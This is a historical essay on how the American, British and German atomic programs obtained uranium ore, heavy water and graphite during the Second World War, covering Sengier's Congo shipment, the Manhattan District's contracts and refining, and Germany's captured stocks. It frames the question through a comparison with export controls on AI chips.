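# Control of uranium ore and heavy water in the wartime atomic programs, compared with control of AI chips

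## Why an atomic bomb program needed tons of uranium and a moderator

The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and, later, the Soviet Union all studied atomic weapons during the Second World War. All of them needed tonnes of uranium. A program that wanted to make plutonium from natural uranium (uranium as it comes from the mine) also needed either hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite or a few tonnes of heavy water. The world's entire stock of heavy water in early 1940 was about 185 kg. Only a handful of companies produced these materials, so governments tried to secure them and keep them from their enemies. Keeping them from enemies is known as denial, and it can be done through purchase, removal, sabotage, bombing or export control.

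Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips from China, hoping that a shortage will hold back its AI development. We can mostly tell from the historical record whether a shortage of materials held back any country's atomic bomb in the 1940s. To do that, we first need to know how much material a bomb program required, which depended on the physics.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

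Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In fission, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it into two fragments, which together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus. The missing mass is released as energy, millions of times more per reaction than in any chemical reaction. The split also releases two or three neutrons. If at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the result is a chain reaction.

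Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, which are atoms with the same chemistry but slightly different weights. Only uranium-235, about 0.7% of the total, splits readily. The other 99.3% is uranium-238, which tends to slow neutrons down and absorb them, so a lump of natural uranium will not explode, however large it is.

One way around this is enrichment, which means separating the uranium-235 from the rest or at least greatly raising its share. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two isotopes because they react identically, so the process has to exploit their difference in weight, which is only three parts in 238. In 1940 nobody had done this on a large scale with any heavy element. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium.

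The other route uses the uranium-238. A nucleus of uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which soon decays into plutonium, and plutonium fissions much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can dissolve the irradiated uranium and extract the plutonium without an enrichment plant. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. This route requires an enormous and steady supply of neutrons, and the practical source is a reactor, an arrangement of uranium and other materials that sustains a controlled chain reaction. Reactors were called "piles" during the war because the early ones were heaps of material.

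Both routes to a bomb use uranium, but only the plutonium route needs graphite or heavy water. Cutting off an enemy's heavy water could therefore block that route but not the other.

### Why natural uranium needs a moderator

Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction even though 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which hinders the reaction. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of some 90 early reactors and reactor experiments, explains why in terms of the speed of the neutrons.

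Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second. If they stay inside the uranium, uranium-238 captures too many of them for the reaction to continue. But a neutron slowed to about 2,000 metres per second is more than 200 times as likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by about 140 to 1, so for every 10 slow neutrons lost to uranium-238, at least 14 cause a fission. Each of those fissions yields two or three neutrons, which leaves a surplus. Reed remarks that slowing the neutrons in effect does the same job as enriching the uranium.

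The surplus is small, and it has to cover every other loss, such as neutrons that escape through the surface of the pile or that impurities absorb.

The substance that slows the neutrons is called a moderator. Its nuclei should be light, because a neutron keeps nearly all its speed when it bounces off a heavy nucleus but can lose most of it in a single collision with a nucleus of about its own weight. The nuclei must also absorb very few neutrons. The builder spreads the uranium through the moderator in separate lumps so that neutrons slow down mostly outside the uranium, away from the uranium-238 that captures them most readily at intermediate speeds.

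Ordinary water looks ideal at first, since it is full of hydrogen, the lightest element there is. It fails on absorption. A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, and, as Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, explains, protons and neutrons pair off easily. In heavy water the hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus already has its neutron and seldom takes another. Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski ran into the problem in Paris in the summer of 1939: blocks of uranium oxide showed more fission when they sat in ordinary water, yet the hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons for the reaction to sustain itself. In London that same summer George Thomson tried about a tonne of oxide with water and then with paraffin wax, which is also rich in hydrogen, and concluded that neither would work. (Most power reactors today do use ordinary water. They get away with it because their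 fuel is enriched.)

Waltham identifies only three practical moderators for natural uranium: heavy water, ultra-pure graphite and beryllium. Beryllium played little part in the wartime programs. When Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago put some into a test pile in 1942, it made no particular difference. Heavy water is much the best of the three, but almost none existed in 1939, because deuterium makes up only about 0.015% of natural hydrogen and separating it takes a great deal of electricity. Graphite was an ordinary industrial product, but it had to be extremely pure, because common contaminants such as boron absorb neutrons so efficiently that a trace can use up the whole neutron surplus.

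Fermi's test piles show how small the margin was. A chain reaction needs a reproduction factor, *k*, of at least 1, where *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The early figures are for a pile of unlimited size, with no leakage. According to Reed, a pile that Fermi's group built in early 1942, with the oxide packed in iron cans, reached about 0.87, and the group attributed a loss of a few percent each to the cans and to impurities in the oxide. Pressing the oxide into lumps and removing the cans raised *k* to about 0.92. It passed 1 that summer, when the group obtained very pure oxide from the Mallinckrodt chemical company. The uranium had to be nearly as pure as the graphite, so a country with plenty of ore could still fail if it couldn't refine the ore well enough.

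### The quantities

When *k* is only slightly above 1, a pile has to be big. Neutrons are produced throughout the volume but escape through the surface, so a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. Below a certain size the reaction dies away, and above it the pile goes critical, meaning the chain reaction sustains itself. A shortage of reactor materials therefore differs from most shortages, because a program with only half the heavy water it needs cannot build a working reactor, even a smaller one.

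Measuring how neutrons behave took little uranium. The Paris group never used more than about 300 kg of oxide. A critical reactor needed far more, as these loads show.

| Reactor | First critical | Moderator | Uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-1, Chicago | December 1942 | 350 tonnes of graphite | about 36 tonnes, mostly as oxide |
| X-10, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | November 1943 | 635 tonnes of graphite | 27 tonnes to go critical, 109 tonnes when full |
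| B reactor, Hanford, Washington | September 1944 | graphite | about 230 tonnes |
| ZEEP, Chalk River, Canada | September 1945 | about 5 tonnes of heavy water | about 3.5 tonnes |
| F-1, Soviet Union | December 1946 | about 400 tonnes of graphite | about 50 tonnes |

Most of these figures come from Reed. For the Canadian reactor ZEEP, Reed gives 15 tons of oxide, but *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) gives 3.5 tons of uranium metal. The builders borrowed the metal from the stock for a larger reactor on the same site. If the lower figure is right, heavy water cut the uranium needed for a first reactor to about a tenth of what Fermi used with graphite. But the reactor needed five tonnes of heavy water, and very little existed. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to Cambridge with the French stock, estimated by 1941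 that a self-sustaining reaction would take 3 to 6 tonnes. They had 185 kg, or 3% to 6% of the amount needed.

A first reactor does not make enough plutonium for a bomb, though. The amount of plutonium a reactor makes goes up with its power, and CP-1 normally ran at half a watt, while the Hanford reactors ran at 250 million watts each. Even X-10, which eventually reached four million watts, made only a little over 320 grams of plutonium before production there ended in January 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

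To get those 6 kg, the Hanford reactors had to irradiate about 24 tonnes of uranium, at 250 grams of plutonium per tonne. Each further bomb required another 24 tonnes. Each reactor also needed an initial load of about 230 tonnes, and Hanford had three reactors working by March 1945, so filling them all once took nearly 700 tonnes. Buyers and sellers measured uranium as "black oxide" (U3O8), which is about 85% uranium by weight. The three loads therefore required some 800 tonnes of oxide, over half of the 1,500 tonnes that the American project had set out to buy in 1942.

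For the enrichment route, the usual figure is 8.3 tonnes of natural uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb, which is best read as a minimum. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235, so 8.3 tonnes contains about 59 kg of the isotope. The bomb held about 60 kg of highly enriched uranium, which was not pure uranium-235, so 8.3 tonnes would be just enough if the plant recovered almost all of the isotope. Real plants left a large part of it in their waste. A plant that recovered half would need nearly 17 tonnes per bomb, and one that recovered a tenth would need 83 tonnes.

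### The prewar trade in radium and uranium

Before 1939, people mined uranium ore almost entirely for the radium in it, which occurs in minute amounts and which hospitals wanted for treating cancer. *Marie Curie et le radium «belge»* (Vanderlinden, 1990) recounts that Marie and Pierre Curie processed eight tonnes of residues from the Joachimsthal mine in Bohemia to extract their first gram. After the First World War, American companies led the radium market and charged more than $100,000 a gram.

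Then Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that owned the exceptionally rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, looked for a company to process its ore. According to Union Minière's own papers, the two leading American producers tried to exploit their position, since nobody else could do the work on that scale. Union Minière decided to have its own plant built at Olen in Belgium and ordered it in late 1921. Construction started in March 1922, and the plant produced its first grams of radium that December. Vanderlinden puts the cost at just under 4 million francs and the revenue from radium over the following decade at close to 600 million. The American producers, who depended on much poorer ore from Colorado and Utah, could not compete. *A brief history of the American radium industry* (1993) describes a business that began and ended within three decades.

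The Belgian monopoly did not last either. In 1930 the prospector Gilbert LaBine found pitchblende, a rich uranium ore, on the shore of Great Bear Lake in northern Canada, and by 1933 his company, Eldorado Gold Mines, was running a refinery at Port Hope, Ontario. Later in the decade Time magazine credited the find with breaking the monopoly and bringing the price of radium down to $25,000 a gram. Eldorado and Union Minière then formed a cartel. Each kept its home market, and they divided the rest of the world 60 to 40 in favour of Union Minière.

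Uranium was left over after producers extracted the radium. The ceramics industry used about 140 tonnes of oxide a year to colour glazes and glass, and photographic firms bought some uranium nitrate. In 1941 the oxide sold for about $4.50 a kilogram, so at *Time*'s price for radium, one gram of radium was worth as much as five and a half tonnes of oxide. Demand was so small that producers had far more uranium than they could sell. Union Minière stopped mining at Shinkolobwe in 1937 with an estimated thirty years' supply, and Eldorado closed its mine in the summer of 1940 with enough for five. The world's two most important uranium mines were therefore idle just as governments began to take an interest in uranium. For the next few years, access to uranium depended on who held the stockpiles and who had a plant that could refine them. Andrews and colleagues note that the Port Hope plant was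 one of the few in the world that could turn pitchblende into oxide.

The uranium in CP-1 corresponds to about 43 tonnes of oxide, less than four months' use by the ceramics industry. A determined buyer could have found that much before the war without objection. The load of one Hanford reactor corresponds to about 270 tonnes, nearly two years' use. A country could therefore do a good deal of reactor physics with its chemical dealers' stocks, and would run out of uranium only when it tried to build production reactors.

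### Four questions about any shortage

Evidence that a material was scarce, or even that an enemy destroyed some of it, does not prove that the scarcity stopped a program. Four things still need checking, for chips as well as ore.

1. How concentrated was the supply? A stage of supply is a chokepoint when so few parties hold it that they can refuse it to others, who have no quick substitute. In the early 1940s geologists knew of substantial concentrated uranium deposits in just four places: the Congo, Great Bear Lake, Colorado and Joachimsthal. Lesser deposits existed in Madagascar, India and Russian Turkestan, and small ones almost everywhere. Uranium was thus a chokepoint for a buyer who insisted on rich ore, and much less of one for a government willing to pay any price and dig up poor ore.

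2. What could replace it? Nothing could practically stand in for uranium itself. For heavy water there was graphite, provided that somebody recognised the purity problem and solved it. And a program without either could still try enrichment.

3. How long would a replacement take? The plant at Olen took about a year, and Eldorado's mine and refinery about three from the first discovery. Three years is half of a world war, so a delay of that length might have decided whether a bomb arrived in time. In a rivalry that goes on for decades it matters a good deal less.

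4. Was this material the binding constraint, the shortage that actually limited the program, so that more of anything else would not have speeded it up? This is the hardest of the four, because a program can be short of several things at once and only one of them may be setting the pace. The American enrichment effort is a good example. Ore from the Congo was already arriving faster than the refiners could process it in 1943. Yet *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) estimates that the United States would not have had enough enriched uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until mid-September 1945, and that such bombs would have followed one another about two months apart. The enrichment plants set that pace. Another thousand tonnes of ore in the warehouse would not have brought the second bomb forward by a day.

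## How the United States obtained the Belgian Congo's uranium ore

In 1939 the richest uranium ore in the world lay above ground at Shinkolobwe, beside a mine that had closed two years earlier. Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, had no pressing use for it. The American bomb project eventually got about two-thirds of its uranium from the Congo. It got the first 1,139 tonnes of ore because of a decision Sengier made before the Army had a bomb project.

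### From a warning in London to a warehouse on Staten Island

Sengier visited London in May 1939, and a fellow director arranged for him to meet Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the British government on defence. The Foreign Office had learned that Union Minière held 59 tonnes of ore concentrate in Britain and about 180 tonnes of refined oxide in Belgium. The government bought one ton for £709. As Sengier was leaving, Tizard told him that he had in his hands "something that may mean a catastrophe to your country and mine" if an enemy got hold of it.

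That September Sengier left for New York, with authority to run the company's business if war cut Belgium off from the Congo. Before leaving, he arranged for the radium and uranium at the Olen refinery to go to Britain and the United States. The radium, about 120 grams, got out, but the Germans captured most of the uranium in May 1940.

Sengier then began to worry that Germany would take over the Congo as well. In August 1940 he ordered part of the African stockpile shipped to America (in May, according to *Edgar Sengier*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). A first shipment of 470 tonnes left the port of Lobito in Angola in September, and 669 tonnes followed in October. By the end of the year all 1,139 tonnes had reached New York, where they were stored in a Staten Island warehouse in 2,006 steel drums marked "uranium ore". According to the National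 Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse*, the British and the French had both offered to buy the uranium, but Sengier sent it to America to keep it from Germany, to protect the company's property, and perhaps to find a higher bidder.

The ore was about 65% uranium oxide, at a time when most mine operators considered 0.03% good. The 1,139 tonnes in the warehouse therefore held about 740 tonnes of oxide, which contained 630 tonnes of uranium. That was enough to start a plutonium industry but not to run one for long, since it amounted to less than three 230-tonne fuel loads for the Hanford reactors. Still, producing the plutonium for a Nagasaki-type bomb required irradiating only about 24 tonnes of uranium, so the ore could have yielded plutonium for 26 bombs.

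### How the Army came to buy it

For almost two years Sengier could not interest the American government in the ore. According to the National Park Service, a State Department official approached him soon after Pearl Harbor because the country badly needed cobalt. Sengier suggested asking for uranium instead, but nothing came of it. In March 1942 he attended a meeting on metals with several government agencies and again found that they wanted cobalt. These officials had a reasonable excuse, since nobody told the State Department about the bomb project until February 1945.

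On 9 July 1942 the S-1 Executive Committee, the group of scientists directing the American atomic work, saw no immediate need for ore beyond the 54 tonnes it had ordered from the Canadian company Eldorado. But a week later Boris Pregel, a dealer who acted as agent for both Eldorado and Union Minière, negotiated the sale of another 320 tonnes to the Americans.

In August the committee learned that Pregel was trying to buy 450 tonnes of Sengier's ore and had applied for a licence to export it to Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope, Ontario. (In the National Park Service's account, Sengier applied for the licence.) The committee had thought it was paying Eldorado to mine ore near the Arctic Circle, but now realised that the ore might be coming from Staten Island. On 11 September Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, asked the Army to impose export controls on uranium.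 By then the licence application had already alerted the committee to a thousand tonnes of rich ore that it needed.

The Army had taken over the bomb project that summer, under the name of the Manhattan District. On 15 September Sengier agreed to release 91 tonnes to Port Hope for testing. On 18 September Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district's second in command, met Sengier at his office on Broadway and wrote out their eight-sentence agreement on a yellow legal pad. The United States would buy all the ore on Staten Island and have first claim on another 2,700 tonnes in the Congo, which it would ship, store and refine at its own expense. African Metals, Union Minière's American subsidiary, would keep the radium in the ore.

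Five days later they settled on a price of $1.60 a pound of oxide, of which African Metals got a dollar and Eldorado got 60 cents for refining. This comes to about $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the $4.50 the ceramics trade had been paying the year before and the 6.30 Canadian dollars in Pregel's July deal. The owner of the world's richest uranium deposit accepted this lower price even though the buyer needed the ore urgently and had almost unlimited money. Sengier opened a special bank account for the payments, and the government told the Federal Reserve to ignore it.

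### What the contracts covered

Over the next fifteen months, the Army signed several contracts with African Metals. The oxide column is the tonnage multiplied by the grade.

| Contract | Ore (tonnes) | Grade (% oxide) | Oxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | 1,905 | 65 | 1,240 |
| | 907 | 20 | 180 |
| Early May 1943 | 254 | 70 | 180 |
| Late May 1943 | 481 | 65 | 310 |
| | 975 | 20 | 195 |
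| | 9,300 | 10 | 930 |
| | 1,815 | 6 | 110 |
| December 1943 | up to 10,890 | about 2.7 | 295 |
| December 1943, newly mined | about 450 | 20 to 60 | 160 |

These contracts add up to about 27,000 tonnes of ore containing 3,600 tonnes of oxide, of which refiners had extracted 3,500 tonnes by January 1947. The first line probably includes the Staten Island ore. Sengier's 1940 shipment was far less than half of the Congo stockpile, although the National Park Service and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History both describe it as half. It may have been roughly half of the best ore. Nearly half the oxide in these contracts came in ore that was 20% oxide or less. Union Minière had not thought this ore worth shipping to Belgium, but it was many times richer than almost any ore found elsewhere.

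The price rose during 1943. In early May the government paid $1.045 a pound for only 85% of the uranium in the ore, presumably to allow for losses in refining, so each pound in the ore cost about 89 cents. In late May it paid $1.25 a pound for 90% to 93% of the uranium. By December it was paying $1.35 to $1.40 for every pound, although this was for fresh ore that had to be mined from an open cut.

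Under the late May contract, the government had to return at least 95% of the ore's radium, in a sludge, and owed African Metals $12 for each missing milligram. In December 1943, a year after the first chain reaction in Chicago, the government bought the poorest ore with its radium included, at $9 per milligram of radium. The ore contained about 85 grams of radium, which cost about $770,000, more than the uranium in the same ore, which cost at most $730,000.

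### Shipping, labour and secrecy

Sengier advised sending the ore in 16-knot freighters, which could outrun submarines, rather than in convoys, and the Army agreed. The first three shipments sailed in October and November 1942, and from December to May about 410 tonnes of ore a month crossed the Atlantic. The Army regarded the Angolan port of Lobito as a security risk because Angola belonged to neutral Portugal. From late January 1943 it sent all the seaborne ore through Matadi, the Congo's own port. The ore travelled by train to the Kasai River, by barge to Léopoldville and by train again to the coast, in barrels now labelled "Special Cobalt".

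Two shipments, carrying about 180 tonnes of ore in total, were lost at sea. A submarine sank the first ship in late 1942. The Army's procurement notes attribute the loss of the second, in early 1943, to the enemy, but it may have been an accident. If the ore was 65% oxide, the two cargoes held about 100 tonnes of uranium, as much as Hanford irradiated for four bombs. The losses do not seem to have caused any delay, because more ore was reaching the United States than refiners could process.

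Congolese workers dug, sorted and loaded this ore under a colonial government that tolerated little protest. When Union Minière's African workers went on strike for higher pay in December 1941, soldiers fired on a crowd of them in Elisabethville and killed dozens. Uranium mining could also expose workers to radon, a radioactive gas. At the Canadian mine at Great Bear Lake, radon built up where the men were working after managers brought in electric heaters and reduced ventilation to thaw the rock.

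American intelligence officers in the Congo watched for uranium being smuggled to Germany, while pretending to investigate diamond smuggling. Uranium smuggling probably mattered little, because a reactor needs tonnes of it and Germany already had the stocks from Belgium.

In March 1943 the Soviet Union asked for uranium under Lend-Lease, the program through which the United States supplied its allies. American officials licensed the export of about 320 kg of uranium oxide and a similar weight of uranium nitrate, followed by 11 kg of uranium metal in April and 1 kg of heavy water in November. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the whole atomic project since September 1942, thought that a refusal would reveal to Moscow that the Americans were working on a bomb. Denying any material carries a similar risk, because the denial shows that the material is important. The amounts sent were harmless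 in themselves, containing less than 1% of the uranium later used in the first Soviet reactor.

### The bottleneck in refining and metal

By early 1943 the ore was piling up at an Army depot in upstate New York. Shipments came to 410 tonnes a month, containing about 175 tonnes of oxide if half of the ore was the 20% grade. Port Hope, which did most of the refining at this stage, could handle 27 tonnes a month before the war and 140 after Eldorado enlarged it. Andrews and colleagues record that Port Hope refined all of the Staten Island ore, which it had capacity for because the Canadian mine was only just restarting. Companies in Pennsylvania and New York State took some of the later shipments. The rest was stored, first at the depot, then at Oak Ridge, and from November 1943 in a warehouse at Middlesex, New Jersey.

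Port Hope turned ore into black oxide, which still contained traces of elements that absorb neutrons, such as gadolinium, and had to be purified before it could be used in a reactor. In April 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, asked the Mallinckrodt company of St. Louis to purify it. The method was a century old, but nobody had used it outside a laboratory. The company dissolved the oxide in nitric acid to make uranyl nitrate, then mixed that with ether, which takes up the uranyl nitrate and leaves most of the impurities behind. Further heating turned the nitrate into a very pure brown oxide. Ether explodes easily, so the company had to chill it to 0 °C before pumping in the hot solution.

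Mallinckrodt had a pilot plant working by mid-May and was making about a ton of brown oxide a day by July. It shipped the last of its first 60-ton order the day before the two sides agreed on the terms. Once its purification process worked, the refinery at Port Hope only had to produce oxide of about 97% purity, and Mallinckrodt did the remaining purification in St. Louis. This saved both plants a good deal of time.

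Production reactors needed uranium metal, and the project had almost no supply of it at first. The only commercial supplier was Westinghouse, which made the metal in vats on the roof of a New Jersey factory, using sunlight to drive the chemical reaction, and sold it in quarter-sized pieces for about $20 a gram. An orange-sized sphere that one of the Chicago physicists wanted would have cost $200,000 and taken a year to make. A second company, Metal Hydrides, could make a few pounds by another method, but its chemicals contained boron, which made the metal unfit for reactors.

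A group at Iowa State College in Ames worked out how to make uranium metal. They packed uranium tetrafluoride (which the plants called green salt and made from brown oxide) into a lime-lined steel vessel with calcium and heated it. The calcium combined with the fluorine and left uranium metal. On 3 August 1942 this produced a 20-gram button, and by September the group was casting billets of about 5 kg. Metal was still so scarce in December that the first reactor, CP-1, ran mostly on oxide. But by April 1945 the Ames plant had made 882 tonnes, enough to load a Hanford reactor nearly four times, and companies were also producing the metal.

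The shortage of refining capacity did not last. Mallinckrodt's brown oxide output, planned at 47 tonnes a month, rose to about 150, which was what the project needed. Linde, a gas company with a plant at Tonawanda, New York, stopped making brown oxide in early 1944 because Mallinckrodt could nearly cover the demand. In mid-1944, before the first Hanford reactor started up, DuPont closed its green salt plant because the capacity to make green salt now exceeded the supply of brown oxide. That October, the electromagnetic enrichment plant at Oak Ridge urgently requested 36 tonnes of another compound. A company that had made it only in the laboratory was in production three weeks later.

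Nichols, who was responsible for all of this, recalled it in a 1965 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*. He said the New York office handled everything from buying ore to making metal, and that Groves paid it very little attention because it was "never in any trouble". Nichols was praising his own work, but the stored ore and idle plants of 1944 support his account. So does the project's spending, which by the end of 1946 came to $27.6 million on raw materials and $58.6 million on refining and processing them.

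### Canada and Colorado

The Manhattan District is usually said to have acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide by January 1947, though the amounts from each source add up to slightly more.

| Source | Oxide (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 68.3% |
| Colorado Plateau | 1,224 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 1,031 | 11.1% |
| Captured in Europe | 436 | 4.7% |
| Bought on the American market | 245 | 2.6% |

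The Congo's share in this table is misleading for the war years because it includes ore delivered too late to be used in the wartime bombs. Between Japan's surrender and July 1946, the Congo delivered ore containing more than 2,500 tonnes of oxide to the United States and Britain, most of it after the big mine reopened under a 1944 Anglo-American agreement.

Canadian ore was much poorer than the Congo's. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts it at 0.02% uranium, which is surely too low. The usual figure is about 1%, and miners found one vein with 5% oxide. The mine's location on Great Bear Lake was a bigger problem. Boats could reach it only between July and early October, and an advance party that flew in to reopen it in April 1942 found the shafts flooded and the timbers rotten. Output kept missing its targets, and between August and December 1943 it fell by more than three-quarters.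 The Army resorted to flying ore out, and moved 270 tonnes that way that year.

The British had meanwhile noticed the price of uranium rising and suspected that Pregel meant to corner the market. In June 1942 they asked the Canadian government to take control of Eldorado. C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, secretly bought a million shares, a quarter of the company, from its founder Gilbert LaBine at $1.25 each, three times the market price. LaBine then helped buy the remaining shares from holders across North America, and in January 1944 Howe announced that the government owned Eldorado.

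Ownership did not secure uranium for the British. In December 1942, while Howe's agents were still collecting shares, Pregel's company ordered 450 tonnes on behalf of the Americans. Together with earlier orders, this would occupy the mine until the end of 1944. The British had already let the Americans, who needed uranium sooner, have 18 tonnes of their own. This left none for the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which was planning a heavy-water reactor. The United States also stopped most of its scientific cooperation that month. Andrews and colleagues describe a laboratory reduced to small experiments with the heavy water that had come from France. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to cooperate again, but Montreal could count on enough uranium and heavy water for a reactor only after Groves reached an agreement with the British physicist James Chadwick in March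 1944. For those fifteen months, Montreal was held back by a lack of materials that the United States had taken.

The American uranium came from mill waste on the Colorado Plateau. Mills there had processed a mineral called carnotite since 1936 for its vanadium, which hardens steel, and had discarded the uranium with the leftover sand, or tailings. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) describes how the Army recovered it. Army officers surveyed the mills in December 1942 and signed contracts with the two main vanadium companies and with the Metals Reserve Company, a government agency that was stockpiling vanadium. New plants at Uravan and Durango treated the tailings to produce a green sludge of uranium and vanadium. A refinery at Grand Junction separated the two and sent a crude uranium concentrate to Linde's plant at Tonawanda, which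 turned it into black oxide. Other mills sent sludge that was already 45% to 50% oxide to a company in Pennsylvania.

It took about 344,000 tonnes of tailings to get 1,224 tonnes of oxide, or 3.6 kg from each tonne. A tonne of the Staten Island ore held as much oxide as 180 tonnes of tailings. Yet the Colorado material was cheaper. Chenoweth's figures work out to 77 cents per pound of oxide, against $1.39 for the Congo and $2.23 for Canada, although the Canadian price included refining that the Colorado price mostly left out. (Chenoweth puts Colorado's share of the total at 14%, slightly above the figure in the table, because he counts only the three mining regions.) Philip Leahy, the lieutenant who ran the Colorado office, did not know what the uranium was for until the Army dropped the bombs. Geologists who searched the plateau for more uranium could not write the word even in their secret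 reports, and used "SOQ" for uranium oxide.

### Could the project have managed without the Congo?

The National Park Service suggests that the United States arguably could not have produced the bombs it dropped on Japan without the Congo ore. The dates and quantities above make this doubtful, at least for the plutonium bomb.

CP-1 did not depend on Congolese ore. It used about 43 tonnes of oxide in December 1942, and Port Hope had been shipping 14 tonnes a month from Canadian stocks since May. Andrews and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that most of the Canadian uranium went into research reactors.

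A rough estimate is possible for the later years, assuming that Canada kept up just under 14 tonnes a month, a rate that matches the 768 tonnes Port Hope had refined from Canadian ore by the end of 1946, and that Colorado's 1,224 tonnes came in evenly from July 1943 to December 1945. The estimate excludes captured uranium, which came too late to help. It also excludes uranium bought on the American market, because African Metals supplied a good deal of refined uranium salts in 1943, and those had originally come from the Congo.

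| By the end of | Oxide from Canada and Colorado | Oxide needed to fill the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | about 1,010 tonnes | about 440 tonnes (CP-1, X-10 and Hanford's first reactor) |
| March 1945 | about 1,340 tonnes | about 980 tonnes (with all three Hanford reactors) |
| June 1945 | about 1,500 tonnes | about 980 tonnes, plus replacement fuel |

On these numbers, the reactors could have started on time, and the Nagasaki bomb could have been ready in August 1945 or not long after. But only about 360 tonnes of oxide would have been left over for enrichment by March 1945, whereas the gaseous and thermal diffusion plants alone eventually received the equivalent of nearly 1,200 tonnes. In principle, 360 tonnes is plenty for one Hiroshima-type bomb, even from a plant that wastes most of its feed, but the planners would have had to run the plants very differently. Without the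 Congo's ore, the project would have reached its original target of 1,500 tonnes by the middle of 1944 about a year late.

The estimate could be too optimistic. Making fuel produced a great deal of scrap, from which DuPont recovered 891 tonnes of oxide, so the project needed much more uranium than the reactors held at any one time. The Colorado plants probably also took a while to reach full output. But the estimate may also be too pessimistic, because the Army didn't use all the American uranium it could have. With Congo ore in the warehouse, it left several Colorado tailings heaps alone as too poor, and for most of 1944 it had Linde set American concentrates aside and refine Congo ore instead. A project short of uranium would have used both the tailings and the concentrates. My best guess is that doing without Congo ore would have delayed the first plutonium bomb by a few months at worst,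 and a program of the size that Groves built by up to a year.

But nobody could have made this calculation in September 1942. The project lacked enough uranium even for its experiments, and no one knew how much a bomb would take. Groves had to decide within months whether to commit to factories that would be useless without ore. More than a thousand tonnes of ore was already on Staten Island and more was on the way, so he could order the factories without first finding out whether Canada and Colorado could supply enough.

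## Germany's uranium from Joachimsthal and captured Belgian stocks

In October 1938, two months before nuclear fission was discovered, Germany annexed the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, which included the old uranium mine at Joachimsthal. In May 1940 the German army overran Belgium and captured most of the uranium at Union Minière's refinery at Olen. These two sources gave Germany far more uranium than it used. Its factories made about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, and in April 1945 the Americans found about 1,000 tonnes of ore and compounds still in storage.

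### Joachimsthal and the export ban

On 29 April 1939 Abraham Esau, who ran the physics section of the Reich Research Council, held a conference on fission in Berlin. As Reed recounts, the conference recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. Germany then stopped selling uranium from Joachimsthal.

Germany's ban on uranium sales from the Czech mines denied other countries very little, since Union Minière and Eldorado had more uranium than they could sell. But when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn that an atomic bomb might be possible, he mentioned the ban as a possible sign of German interest.

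Within days of the outbreak of war, the Army Ordnance Office ordered Esau's bureau to stop its uranium research and took over the uranium oxide he had collected.

The project's first industrial supplier was Auergesellschaft (Auer), a Berlin company whose products included luminous paint. *Production of Luminous Compounds*, a postwar British report from BIOS, records that Auer got the radium for its paint from Joachimsthal pitchblende. Like Union Minière, Auer therefore had leftover uranium with few uses. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Auer's research director, Nikolaus Riehl, read a paper on nuclear energy and saw a business opportunity. Auer offered to supply the Army and produced uranium oxide at Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

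### How much uranium Germany captured in Belgium

Estimates of the Belgian stocks differ widely, partly because they count different things. The British Foreign Office's May 1939 figure of about 180 tonnes covered only refined oxide. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister from 1942, wrote in his memoirs that Germany had seized 1,200 tonnes of uranium ore in Belgium, as quoted in the History Stack Exchange discussion *Did Germany produce ammunition with depleted uranium*. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives over 1,000 tons of "uranium oxide ore", which could mean either ore or oxide. The highest figure in circulation is about 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds.

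The best figure is 1,000 to 1,200 tonnes, by total weight of ore and partly refined material, not just the uranium in it. Speer's number and the amount the Americans found in 1945 both fall in this range, but they may not be independent, because Speer published his memoirs in 1969, after several books on the subject had appeared. The higher figure of 3,200 tonnes is hard to believe. If it refers to oxide, Belgium would have held enough to supply the ceramics industry for 23 years, and nearly as much as the 3,600 tonnes in all the ore that the US Army contracted to buy from African Metals. If it includes poor residues from radium extraction, it is a poor guide to how much uranium Germany could use.

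American records allow a rough estimate of the uranium content. The Manhattan District counted 436 tonnes of oxide as captured in Europe, some of which the Germans had never held. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* describes the removal of more than 80 tons (about 73 tonnes) of "critical material" from an arsenal in Toulouse. Even if all of that was pure oxide, about 360 tonnes remain, containing some 310 tonnes of uranium. If the District's total included everything the Americans removed from Germany, the captured material was about one-third oxide. Sengier's shipment to Staten Island weighed about the same but held twice as much oxide.

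The Germans left some of the stock at Olen and defended the site. Liberation Route's *A German defence belt around "Union Minière"* describes anti-aircraft guns at Olen and two nearby towns. But the factory also processed cobalt and copper, so the guns do not show that Germany valued the uranium in particular.
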